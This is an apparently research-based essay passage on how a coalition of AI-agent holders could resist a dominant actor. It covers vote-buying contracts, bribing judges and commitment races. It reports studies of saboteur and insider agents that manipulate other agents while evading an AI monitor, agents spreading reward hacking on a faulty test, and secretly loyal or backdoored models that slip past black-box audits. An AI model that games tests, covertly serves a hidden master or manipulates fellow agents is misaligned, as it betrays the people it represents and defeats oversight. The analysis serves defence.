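If the dominant actor's AI finds a clever way to gain power, perhaps the coalition can use its larger resources to do the same. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) explores a similar idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that method as if going second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

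Christiano's assumption is that whatever an AI system with its own aims could do to gain influence over the long-term future, a competing group of people of similar size could do something comparable and gain about as much. He explained in the comments that it was a premise for other arguments, not a proven result. If it holds, a coalition with 60% of the resources could copy the dominant actor's investments, research and alliances and keep about 60% of the influence.

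The coalition could copy the dominant actor's method only if its members acted together, which they find difficult, and if they had comparable AI and enough time. Copying the method afterwards is useless if the dominant actor has to succeed only once.

Some goals are also easier to pursue than others. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a forum comment, lists several reasons, including that people can more easily coordinate around simple goals and build institutions for goals that are easy to check. For example, "Increase our market share" is simpler and easier to check than "Build records software that suits ten different hospitals".

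In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai also argued that people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI that defers to them will defer to their mistakes too. Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to pick the strategy and could instead ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it. That instruction is harder for ten coalition members to give than for a single owner, because they would have to agree on who stays in control of what.

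The noughts-and-crosses argument also needs one side's gain to be the other's loss. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, another forum post, describes a game in which this isn't so:

1. Player A can press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. A can also pass, or surrender and let B win.
2. If A passes, B gets the same three choices, with a 60% chance of winning by pressing.
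3. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

Both players value their own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. B values A's victory at 0, but A values B's victory at 2. If B gets a turn, it will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5. A can predict this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

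A had the same button as B and could use it first, but it still lost because B was willing to risk ruin and A wasn't. A coalition whose members could tolerate being dominated is in A's position. If they value being dominated at less than 1.8, they will press the button instead, which ruins both sides 40% of the time. More resources or a better negotiating agent would change this choice only if they also changed the odds.

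One reply in the discussion was that if AI reliably does what its owners want, competition over long-term resources is close to zero-sum. Another was that people mostly use strategy-stealing to look for specific reasons why copying would fail. A coalition would also seem to do best by using it this way, checking which of the conditions hold instead of assuming that it can match its opponent.

### Cheap agents and public agents

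Krier expects the inequality between agents to be temporary because prices will fall, as they did for phones. Work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computing. Besides vouchers, Krier suggests that governments or charities could provide basic agents in the meantime, as the state provides public defenders. Governments could also give everyone a basic allowance of computing power, with extra for important matters such as legal representation and democratic decisions.

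Falling prices should solve the problem of blunders fairly soon, because an agent no longer has to be one of the best to recognise a loss-making contract. They may not solve the problem of relative quality, because a negotiating agent gets worse results when its opponent improves. A dominant actor that develops its own models could also refuse to sell the best one.

The reader who objected to Krier on the Cosmos Institute's site also thought that intelligence might vary much more among AI agents than among people, and that an owner with a stronger agent could cheat the payment system or bribe whoever enforces the contracts. Public funding depends on a government that wants to help, so it fails when the government is the dominant actor.

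Krier relies partly on competition to remove bad agents, because users can switch very easily. Project Deal is evidence against this, since most people who had the worse agent there couldn't tell. Independent testers could have different agents negotiate the same deals and publish the results, so that users wouldn't have to notice the difference themselves.

A coalition could also share one excellent agent. If the agent cost £1 million a year to run, ten hospitals would pay £100,000 each, and a hundred would pay £10,000 each. Large groups find fixed costs like this easiest to fund. The dominant actor would face one strong negotiator instead of ten weak ones, as long as no member agreed to negotiate separately.

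## Can the dominant actor turn conditional contracts against the coalition?

The dominant actor can always offer members separate deals. Buying members off has usually been expensive, because the briber has to pay enough of them to change the outcome. It is also risky for both sides, since the briber may not pay and members may not do what they promised. Contracts that verify what members did and pay them automatically can reduce both risks.

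### A bribe that costs almost nothing

Suppose a coalition has five members, three votes are enough to dissolve it, and each member loses 10 if it ends. The opponent could pay three members slightly more than 10 each, for a total of about 30. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, found a far cheaper method, which is to pay extra for decisive votes. A vote is decisive if the result would have been different without it. The opponent promises each member 11 for a decisive vote to dissolve and 0.01 for any other vote to dissolve. A member then gets:

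| Other members who vote to dissolve | Vote to continue | Vote to dissolve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | −10 | −9.99 |

Each member does better by voting to dissolve in every row, so all five do. No single vote is decisive, because the other four would have ended the coalition anyway. The opponent pays 0.05 to break up a coalition worth 50.

Even if the members agreed beforehand to vote no, each would still gain by breaking the agreement. The opponent can also make its offers privately, because a member's best vote doesn't depend on what the others expect to receive. Dal Bó proves that the method works for groups of any size and under any voting rule short of unanimity.

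Like Tabarrok's refund bonus, the payment of 11 changes enough decisions that it never falls due.

Even a flat payment per vote can exploit members' belief that their own vote won't matter. In *Buying voters* (2024), three members vote on a harmful proposal, and each privately knows their own loss, *v*, which is between 0 and 1. If members accept the bribe whenever their loss is below some cutoff, the chance that a given vote is decisive is 2*v*(1 − *v*) at that cutoff. A member at the cutoff is indifferent when the bribe is

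*b* = 2*v*²(1 − *v*)

The right side is never more than 8/27, or about 0.30. If each member is offered a larger bribe, the only equilibrium is for everyone to accept. The opponent therefore needs to pay about 0.89 in total, as *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* calculates, while the three members lose a combined 1.5 on average. Smaller bribes may also work, but members could settle on refusing them.

These proofs assume perfectly strategic voters. Many people would refuse to betray their allies for a penny, so the opponent would have to pay enough to overcome that reluctance. But an AI delegate instructed only to maximise its holder's payoff would accept a penny.

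### Why members would believe the offer

In the example, if exactly three members vote to dissolve, all three votes are decisive and the opponent owes 33, but by then it already has what it wanted. Members who expect it to break its promise will ignore the offer. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps its word, perhaps to protect its reputation with future committees.

With a self-executing contract, the opponent doesn't need a reputation for keeping its promises. It deposits 33, and the contract checks the votes, pays whatever is due and returns the rest. If all five members vote to dissolve, the opponent gets back 32.95, so the bribe costs only 0.05, but the opponent must be able to afford the full deposit.

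Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) gives three reasons why vote buying usually fails: it is generally a crime, a secret ballot hides whether the seller complied, and the seller can't be sure of payment. When votes are public on a blockchain, a contract solves the last two problems, and false names give some protection from prosecution. The article includes working code for buying votes from holders of the cryptocurrency Ether. Holders deposit their coins in a contract, which votes with the coins and then returns them with a bribe.

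The article also describes a hidden version, the Dark DAO, which uses secure enclaves to buy votes without revealing who sold them. It can recruit sellers and act only once it reaches a secret threshold, so a failed attempt may leave no trace. This is effectively an assurance contract for people who want to betray the coalition, because none of them has to do it alone.

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built two working prototypes of Dark DAOs. They don't consider them a current threat, because a few large holders still dominate most DAOs. But they prove in a simplified model that the risk of mass bribery rises as voting power spreads out. A coalition of many equal members may therefore be more exposed to mass bribery than most DAOs.

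Open markets for votes already exist. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vote-buying market in Curve, a cryptocurrency trading system, exceeds $250 million. LobbyFi, a vote-buying service, commands 8–14% of the votes on major proposals in Arbitrum, a blockchain network. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* (Colebrander and Nave) notes supporters' argument that such markets get passive holders to take part. The figures are good evidence that people will sell votes they care little about, but much weaker evidence that members would sell out a coalition that protects them.

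### Bribing the judges

A coalition could settle questions such as whether a member is really on strike by asking a panel of judges and paying each judge only for agreeing with the majority. Judges who expect the others to answer honestly then have a financial reason to do the same. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way that Andrew Miller devised to break this method.

Suppose nine judges can each earn 100, and the member really is on strike. The opponent promises, through a self-executing contract, to pay 101 to every judge who votes "not on strike" if the majority votes "on strike". A judge then gets:

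| | Most judges vote "on strike" | Most judges vote "not on strike" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "on strike" | 100 | 0 |
| Vote "not on strike" | 101 | 100 |

A judge earns more by lying in both columns, so even one who is certain that the attack will fail gains by joining it. If all nine judges lie, the opponent pays nothing. The opponent has to deposit only 404, because at most four of the nine judges can be in the minority.

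The coalition could require deposits from judges and take them from those who vote with the minority, with larger losses when the vote is close. The attacker then has to offer a bribe larger than the deposit, but still pays nothing if the attack succeeds. Buterin suggests that we might assume nobody is rich enough to attempt it, which is a poor assumption about a dominant actor. He also considers having the judges split their votes so that the truth narrowly wins and the minority collects the bribe. This fails because each judge would do better by always voting for the lie.

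Buterin points out that Bitcoin has a similar weakness and has survived, possibly because enough participants are altruistic. A coalition can avoid the attack by not paying judges to agree with each other. A bribe would not sway an AI judge with fixed instructions, although the opponent could still try to mislead it.

### Proof for allies is proof for a briber

An opponent offering conditional bribes and a coalition that returns deposits only to members who kept their word both need to know how each member acted. A method that lets a member prove to its allies that it voted to continue also lets it prove to the opponent that it voted to dissolve. Secure enclaves have the same weakness, because they can confirm whether a member's AI delegate is running the coalition's software or the briber's. Program equilibrium does too, because it relies on delegates whose code others can read.

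Designers of electronic voting faced this problem earlier. Some systems gave voters a cryptographic receipt showing how they had voted, which would also have let them sell their votes. Later systems gave no receipt. Hacking Distributed argues that even these can't prevent vote buying if voters create their own cryptographic keys on unsupervised machines, as blockchain users do. If a coalition knows who its members are, it could issue their keys under supervision and have them vote in a controlled place.

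Dal Bó's analysis shows how much secrecy is worth. Applied to the five-member coalition, it gives these prices:

| Rule for dissolving the coalition | Approximate cost to the opponent |
|---|---|
| Open vote, three of five | 0.05 |
| Secret ballot, three of five, with only the result published | 30 |
| Open vote, three of five; anyone who votes to dissolve loses a deposit of 8 | 32 |
| Open vote, all five must agree | 50 |

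With a secret ballot, the opponent can reward only the result, so it has to compensate three members in full. It can no longer destroy 50 in value for almost nothing, but it can still do so by paying 30.

Publishing the vote count weakens this protection. If the count is 5–0, everyone knows how everyone voted. Dal Bó also found that some complicated bribes based only on the count could work for negligible sums. He considered them impractical in a general election because the briber would have to advertise them, but putting the offer in a public contract advertises it.

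Vote totals reveal more about individual choices when votes are weighted. If one member has 1.2 votes and all the others have exactly 1, a total with a fraction must include that member's vote. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this on 3,844 past DAO votes and could recover a significant share of individual choices from the totals alone. They propose adding random noise to the published totals while always reporting the true winner. In their calculations, which used real votes and simulated bribes, this made bribery about 4.1 times as expensive on average when changing the result required at least five voters. It helped much less when a few large holders dominated.

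### Penalties, vetoes and counter-offers

The penalty in the table works because the opponent has to reimburse members for it. The opponent needs four members to vote its way to ensure that no single vote is decisive, so if each deposit is 8, it has to pay 32. A penalty below 7.5 would protect the coalition less well than a secret ballot. The coalition can't easily combine a penalty with a secret ballot, because it can only punish votes it can see. If members can't afford large deposits, they should probably vote in secret.

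This penalty applies to the vote, which the coalition can see. Penalties for secretly accepting a bribe are weaker because hidden contracts make it harder to detect.

Dal Bó also shows that members can raise the price of a bribe as high as they like by agreeing that those who vote for the opponent must pay those who vote against it. Members must sign before the opponent makes its offers, have enough money to pay, and be able to enforce the agreement. Dal Bó thought political parties might enforce it. A self-executing contract could do so for a coalition, as long as it keeps control of the deposits after the coalition dissolves.

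Requiring unanimity gives the best protection in the table, but it makes other decisions cheap to block. If all five members must agree to begin a strike, and each expects to gain 10 from it, the opponent can prevent it by paying one of them slightly more than 10. The coalition therefore needs to identify the decisions the opponent would most like to pay members to approve, and require unanimity only for those.

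The coalition or an outside ally could also make a counter-offer. Dal Bó notes that free bribery disappears when rivals can bid for the same votes, but can survive if entering the contest costs them even a little. Making a counter-offer also requires money and knowledge of the original bribe, and a Dark DAO is designed to hide that bribe. If the coalition promised in advance to match any bribe, members would have a reason to seek bribes.

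### The advantage of committing first

Contracts can make both threats and bribes believable. Suppose a hospital would gain 8 by joining the coalition. The supplier threatens to cut off any hospital that joins, in which case the hospital would lose 20 and the supplier 5. Without a binding commitment, the hospital can ignore the threat, because the supplier would be worse off if it carried it out. If the supplier first deploys a contract that cuts off members automatically, the hospital does better by staying out.

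If the hospital commits first, the result reverses. Once it has joined irrevocably, the supplier's contract can't change its decision and would only cost the supplier 5. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves more generally that being able to deploy such a contract is equivalent to being the player who commits before the others.

Committing first can give an actor a very large advantage. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), two vendors are selling to one buyer, and the vendor that commits first can charge the buyer the item's full value by making its commitment depend on what the other players commit to. A dominant supplier might use a similar contract to stop a rival from rescuing the hospitals.

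A coalition may need its defences in place before its opponent deploys a contract. Landis and Schwartzbach prove in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) that once one player has a successful threat, another player can't undo it by committing last. In one of their examples, a third player can protect the victim by committing before the others, but not by committing after them.

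Landis and Schwartzbach also examine two contracts that hold deposits during a sale. In one, the seller can refuse to send the item unless the buyer commits to falsely disputing its delivery. The buyer gives in if the item is worth more than the price plus the lost deposit. The other contract sends disputes to an outside judge and resists this attack. With more than two players, checking whether a contract is safe can be computationally intractable. A coalition could test its contract against known attacks, but that wouldn't prove it safe against others.

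Coalitions can also benefit from committing first. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies users who bid against each other to have their transactions processed. Under certain conditions, one user can deploy a contract that gets that user's transaction processed almost free and forces the others into a cheap lottery for the remaining places. All the users gain on average, and only the operator who collects the fees loses. The first user has in effect organised the buyers against a powerful seller, though it gets the best terms.

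### Signing together, or refusing to listen

Simultaneous signing can stop one member from dictating terms to the others. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) proposes a contract that collects everyone's deposits and conditional commitments, finds a set of actions consistent with all the commitments, and carries out those actions.

Suppose each of the ten hospitals can contribute up to £40,000, in steps of £10,000. Each commits to match the average of the other nine, rounded down. If all ten do this, the contract can require them all to pay £40,000. If one instead commits to paying nothing, the average the others must match falls to about £35,600, so they pay £30,000. As the average keeps falling, contributions drop step by step to zero, so the free-rider gains nothing. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that the matching commitment is safe, meaning that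 a hospital never gets less by making it than it could have guaranteed itself otherwise.

The dominant actor only has to bribe one hospital to commit to zero. Simultaneous signing also can't stop it from making threats beforehand. The proofs cover players inside the contract who know each other's payoffs, not an outsider who offers bribes or makes threats.

If both sides try to commit first, they may both commit too soon. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, compares this to two drivers heading towards each other who both throw away their steering wheels. Suppose the coalition binds itself to refuse less than 60% of a shared gain, and the dominant actor binds itself to refuse less than 50%. Each may think its demand is fair, but they can no longer make a deal. Kokotajlo expects AI to make such commitments easier, because an AI can bind itself by changing its own code. The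 argument is theoretical, and Kokotajlo describes the claims as weakly held.

The members could instead tell their delegates to ignore outside commitments. If the supplier knows that the hospital's delegate will join regardless of any threat, it has no reason to make one. But if the supplier commits to a threat before it learns this, the hospital still joins and loses 12 overall, and the supplier loses 5. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, proposed a version of this rule for superintelligent AI, in which each side avoids simulating the other until it has committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the proposal might stop small clashes from escalating.

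Bribes are harder to ignore than threats. A delegate can follow a rule never to read outside offers, but the member who owns it can still read them. That member can then give the delegate new instructions, unless the delegate's commitment is already binding.

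## Could the dominant actor infiltrate the coalition or corrupt its tools?

A hospital that takes the supplier's bribe may be more useful to the supplier as an infiltrator that stays in the coalition, hears every plan and votes on every proposal. The dominant actor could instead manipulate the members' AI delegates, or gain control of the models and the platform that the delegates run on.

### A saboteur at the table

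*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) measured what one saboteur can do to a negotiation. In its test, TASMAN, five AI agents represent organisations planning a joint project. The project has five open issues, such as budget and location, with four options each. Every agent privately scores the options and has a minimum total it can accept. The agents take turns proposing a complete package, and the first package to win four of the five votes becomes the deal. If none does within 15 rounds, there is no deal. One agent secretly wants no deal and hides this behind plausible objections. The same five agents play 20 games in a row, each about a new project.

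Each game in the main setting had 1,024 possible packages, of which 8 to 10 were acceptable to all four honest agents, so those agents could always have reached a deal without the saboteur. Two of the four were hard bargainers, who held out for more than their minimum. Groups built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal in only 47% of games, and groups built on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5%.

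The researchers then let agents carry trust scores from one game to the next. Under one of three methods, each agent counted the favourable and unfavourable things that another had done, and software turned the running totals, *r* and *s*, into a score:

trust = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A party with no record scores 0.5, and one with four favourable observations and one unfavourable scores 0.71. Older evidence counts for less. Under the other two methods, the agents set the scores themselves, using either a fixed list of behaviours or their own criteria. By the fifth game of the main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82% of assessments under all three methods.

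Knowing who the saboteur was did surprisingly little for them. These are the shares of games that ended in a deal when agents chose their own criteria:

| | Gemini, main setting | Grok, main setting | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Scores only | 47% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| Scores, with advice on using them | 47% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |
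| The same advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 41.5% | 36.5% | 31% | 49% |

Without the advice, no scoring method raised agreement by more than chance could explain. With the advice, Grok's agreement rate rose by 12 points in the main setting and 23 points in the setting with one hard bargainer. Gemini's rate stayed the same in the main setting, although its agents were better than Grok's at spotting the saboteur with this method.

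In about 90% of Gemini's failed games in the main setting where its agents had trust scores, an honest agent had proposed a package that every honest agent could accept, but a single hard bargainer had rejected it along with the saboteur. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it noticed in fewer than 1% of cases that the saboteur's "no" had made its own vote decisive. Some agents treated the saboteur's expected "no" as proof that the package would fail anyway. The advice helped Grok's agents because they began to design packages that could pass without the saboteur's vote.

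A coalition could build that reasoning into its voting rule. When a deal needs four votes out of five and one voter always refuses, each of the other four has a veto. Suppose one of them proposes a good package and each of the other three independently has an 80% chance of accepting it. The package passes 51% of the time if it needs four votes and 90% of the time if it needs three. As with bribes, the lower threshold suits decisions that the opponent wants to block, such as starting a boycott, but not a vote to dissolve the coalition.

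TASMAN probably overstates how vulnerable some models are to a saboteur. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini and Grok because those models had more room to improve, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in about 95% of games despite the saboteur, although GPT-5.4 Mini sometimes accepted less than its own minimum. TASMAN probably also understates the threat from a patient infiltrator, because its saboteur obstructed every game and so gave the other players plenty of evidence. A patient infiltrator would cooperate for 19 games, build an excellent trust score, and betray the group in the twentieth. Reputation scores are therefore a decent defence against routine obstruction but a poor one against betrayal at the decisive moment.

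### Persuasion from inside

An infiltrator can also change how the honest members vote. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of GPT-4o agents were asked to gather at one point on a line, with no reason to prefer any particular point. Groups succeeded 95% of the time without an insider and 83–86% of the time with one. The results are preliminary and quite noisy, since one of the ten personality mixes tested did better with an insider.

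A later experiment by an overlapping team found much more damage. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained an insider to persuade three honest agents, all running a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B. The honest agents' success rate in the gathering game fell from 46% to 14%. In a second test, the agents debated exam questions, and the share of the honest agents' majority answers that were correct fell from 69% to 25%. The insider's vote didn't count in either test, so it could lower these scores only through what it said to the honest agents.

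An AI monitor that read the debates flagged this insider in only 13% of them. Most of the insider's effect disappeared when Ju and colleagues retrained the honest agents on examples of its attempts, teaching them to keep the answer they would have given without it. A coalition could buy or build delegates trained this way, but it would have to repeat the training as opponents improved, and a delegate that never changes its position is no use in a negotiation. The researchers could also tell when an agent had been wrong to give way, because the exam questions had right answers. Ten hospitals deciding whether to delay their boycott by a month would have no known right answer to check against.

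The dominant actor might also slow a coalition down just by starting a rumour that it has someone inside. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of agents try to settle on a number, again with nothing at stake. Even with no traitors, only 41.6% of games ended in valid agreement, and larger groups did worse. For the better of the two models, telling the agents that traitors might be present cut the rate from 75% to 59%, although there were none. When the researchers did add traitors, the group usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number.

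### How many traitors can a group survive?

Computer scientists have studied this question since about 1980. Suppose three hospitals must decide together whether to leave the supplier, and one of them is disloyal. Hospital A tells C to leave. Hospital B tells C that A told it to stay. C can't work out whether A gave two different instructions or B is lying, so it doesn't know whom to follow. With a fourth hospital, C gets one more report and can go with the majority.

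The general result is that *n* members can guarantee agreement despite *f* traitors only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Ten members can therefore tolerate three traitors, and a hundred can tolerate 33. According to *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), this requires that every member can contact every other directly, messages arrive on time, recipients know who sent them, and the loyal members follow a suitable procedure exactly. If members can sign messages with unforgeable signatures, C could demand to see A's signed instruction, and an honest majority is then enough. The limit without signatures applies to the number of identities, so an opponent with 40 fake members out of 100 exceeds it.

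TASMAN's groups had one traitor among five, which is within the theorem's bound, and still failed about half the time. The theorem assumes that loyal members don't mind which option they agree on, but TASMAN's honest agents wanted different things, as coalition members do.

AI agents also don't follow procedures exactly. Anand and Pappas asked 15 honest agents, running a small Meta model, to agree on a number while two traitors pushed towards the extremes. The agents succeeded in 9 of 30 games. When software discarded the two highest and two lowest proposals before the agents saw them, they succeeded in 30 of 30. The filter also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of traitors.

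Ten hospitals could use this filter to settle how much each should contribute. If up to three of them might be infiltrators, they discard the three highest and three lowest figures. Whatever the infiltrators propose, the four remaining figures must lie between the lowest and highest honest ones. An infiltrator can still shift the result within that range, and the filter will sometimes discard the figure from an honest hospital with unusual needs.

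In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) propose a similar rule for written answers. Software measures how similar the answers are in meaning and picks the one closest to a large enough share of the others. The rule withstood every attack they tried, including attacks designed to defeat it, while some existing rules failed every time. It assumes that most agents are honest and that honest answers resemble one another. The second assumption is reasonable for a question of fact, such as whether a member missed a payment, but less so for a question about what the coalition should demand.

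All these rules protect a coalition's decisions but not its secrets, because a single infiltrator can leak a plan. If each member independently has a 2% chance of being disloyal, a coalition of ten has an 18% chance of containing at least one infiltrator. For a coalition of a hundred, the chance is 87%, even though it could outvote dozens of infiltrators. A large coalition should therefore choose plans that still work when the opponent knows about them.

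### Manipulating honest members' agents

The dominant actor may find it easier to mislead a loyal hospital's AI delegate than to recruit the hospital. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of AI agents built on ten models against six kinds of attack and found the teams highly vulnerable.

Misleading one agent can be enough to mislead a group. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), attackers who understood only one of two agents tried to bring both to a false conclusion. They succeeded 98.6% of the time when the second agent was a copy of the first, and between 7.6% and 96.5% of the time when it was one of five other models. Using different models therefore does not reliably protect a group, and it would be difficult to know in advance which models can be misled together. The models tested are all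 small and old by now.

Agents can also go wrong by copying each other, even when nobody attacks them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that solved programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. Vaid arranged some of the agents into 12 networks of 256, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

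In another of the experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw one cheated too. Honest warnings worked better. In small teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated after one cheat if nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

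This suggests that an infiltrator could damage a coalition just by breaking its terms in view of other delegates. The coalition should announce violations quickly, before anyone treats them as normal, and name the broken term without explaining how the member evaded it. Restarting delegates may also help. Agents that had seen cheating accepted went on to cheat 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

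The choice of model mattered more than any of this, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time. Gaming a broken test is also quite different from betraying an ally, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. There is little evidence from real deployments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where bad behaviour seems to have spread among a swarm of agents through a message board, but notes that the agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

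### Mixing models as a defence

If copies of one model fall for the same tricks, a group of different models should be harder to mislead. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested this with groups of three agents that debated hard maths problems. They took the problems that every honest agent had answered correctly at first, and counted how often at least one of them later switched to a wrong answer:

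| Group | Correct answers later lost |
|---|---|
| Three honest copies of Llama 3.1 70B | 14% |
| Two honest copies and one hostile copy | 31% |
| One honest copy, one hostile copy and an honest agent from another family | 6% |

Replacing one honest copy with an honest outsider more than cancelled the saboteur's effect. Some of the gain may have come from ability, because the outsider, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is newer and probably better at maths. When the other agents ran GPT-4.1, the outsider helped less, cutting the losses from 9% to 5%.

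The outsider could be hostile. In groups with no other saboteur, the Llama agents finished with 42% of their answers correct when all three agents were honest copies, 71% when one was an honest outsider and 22% when the outsider was hostile. On those figures, adding an outsider raises average accuracy if the chance that it is hostile is below about 59%. That margin is generous if hostile outsiders turn up by chance, but a dominant actor would try to make sure that the outsider worked for it.

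Hostile agents may also benefit from running a variety of models. According to *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), an agent's accuracy falls as the number of hostile peers grows, and falls further when those peers run different models from its own. In one test with three hostile peers, the agent's accuracy fell from 46% to 33% when two of the three ran a different model. Perhaps the agent treated agreement between different models as independent confirmation.

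### One supplier for everyone

Suppose all ten hospitals use delegates built on the same model, and a forged document has a 10% chance of fooling it. If it fools one delegate, it will probably fool all ten. If the hospitals used ten models with unrelated weaknesses, the chance that the document would fool more than three, exceeding the traitor bound, would be about 1.3%. Real models fall somewhere in between, because developers train them on much of the same text. A shared model may also favour certain kinds of compromise, and if the mediator and the auditor run on it too, nobody in the coalition would be able to notice.

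The classical bound assumes a fixed number of traitors, but anyone who compromises a supplier can make traitors of all its customers' delegates at once. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives this as one reason the bound may not apply to AI agents.

The bound also means that a coalition of any size needs at least four suppliers to survive the loss of any one, because fewer than a third of the delegates can depend on each. Ten hospitals, for example, could split 3, 3, 3 and 1 across four suppliers. If they sign their messages, they need only an honest majority, so three suppliers are enough.

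Spreading the risk across several suppliers makes leaks more likely. If each supplier independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, a coalition with one supplier has a 5% chance of losing everything. With four suppliers, the chance that two or more are compromised is only about 1.4%, but the chance that at least one can leak what it sees is about 19%. The coalition might therefore use many models for voting and checking but show its most sensitive plans to only one or two. It may also have to compensate members who end up with the weaker models.

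### Hidden loyalties

A supplier's model could also favour the dominant actor by design. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. If the dominant actor develops the model, it doesn't have to break into the supplier's systems. A coalition of AI holders depends on their AI obeying them, but a secretly loyal model would obey the dominant actor when it mattered.

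Nobody has publicly shown that a company has done this on purpose. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes the nearest case, in which xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions in July 2025. xAI called the behaviour unintended, but it still shows that a widely used model can defer to its owner without telling its users.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish a general bias, which ordinary testing finds fairly easily, from a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only in certain circumstances, and a full loyalty, which makes the model look for chances to help its master in any situation. In June 2026 they thought backdoors were already feasible, but that models still lacked the awareness and initiative for a full loyalty. Models have improved quickly since then, so a coalition shouldn't rely on that judgement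 for long. A backdoor alone would be a serious threat, because a delegate would only have to misbehave once, in the decisive vote.

They recommend four layers of defence: securing the developer's systems, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring and blocking what it does in use. A coalition that rents a model can't do the first two, and can audit the finished model only from outside. Outside testing is weak. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that auditors could hardly tell secretly loyal models from ordinary ones unless they knew whom the models served, and even then they detected few of them. Even with access to the training data, a coalition couldn't be sure the model was safe, because Anthropic researchers showed in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

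The coalition does have one advantage over a general auditor because it knows whom to suspect. It could test a delegate on hundreds of pairs of cases that differ only in whether one option benefits the dominant supplier or an unrelated company. If the delegate's choices differ within pairs, that is evidence of bias. This test would probably catch a broad loyalty to the supplier but miss a backdoor triggered by a particular signal.

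Blocking actions is more dependable than detecting motives. A gate like the Airlock would protect the strike fund even from a disloyal delegate, but it couldn't stop the delegate from giving bad advice. The research agenda also recommends buying from several vendors and getting evaluation tools from a different source than the models they evaluate, because an attacker with access to a model's training can also corrupt its monitor.

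### Open-weight models

Members can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The supplier then can't read their conversations, cut them off or quietly replace the model. Researchers can also examine the model's internals for as long as they like. If the dominant actor owns the best closed models, running an open-weight model may be the coalition's only safe choice.

Running a model yourself doesn't remove a secret loyalty that somebody trained into it before release. Researchers have built secretly loyal models for testing by modifying open-weight ones, so a coalition should check that its copy matches the developer's original. Even if it matches, the coalition has to trust that the developer didn't train in a loyalty.

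The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones. That lag should matter little for summarising proposals, counting votes, comparing documents and drafting routine terms, which don't require the most capable model. It matters more for predicting what a stronger opponent will do next. A coalition could use open-weight models for everything that involves its money, votes and secrets, and ask a leading closed model only general strategy questions, with names and figures removed.

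### Who should run the platform?

Even with good models, somebody has to run the service through which the delegates find each other, exchange messages and vote. The operator has several kinds of power:

| What the operator controls | Risk if it serves the dominant actor | Partial defence |
|---|---|---|
| The list of members | The opponent learns whom to threaten or bribe | Hide names until enough members have joined |
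| Delivery of messages | Warnings and votes arrive late or never | Keep a second channel with another company |
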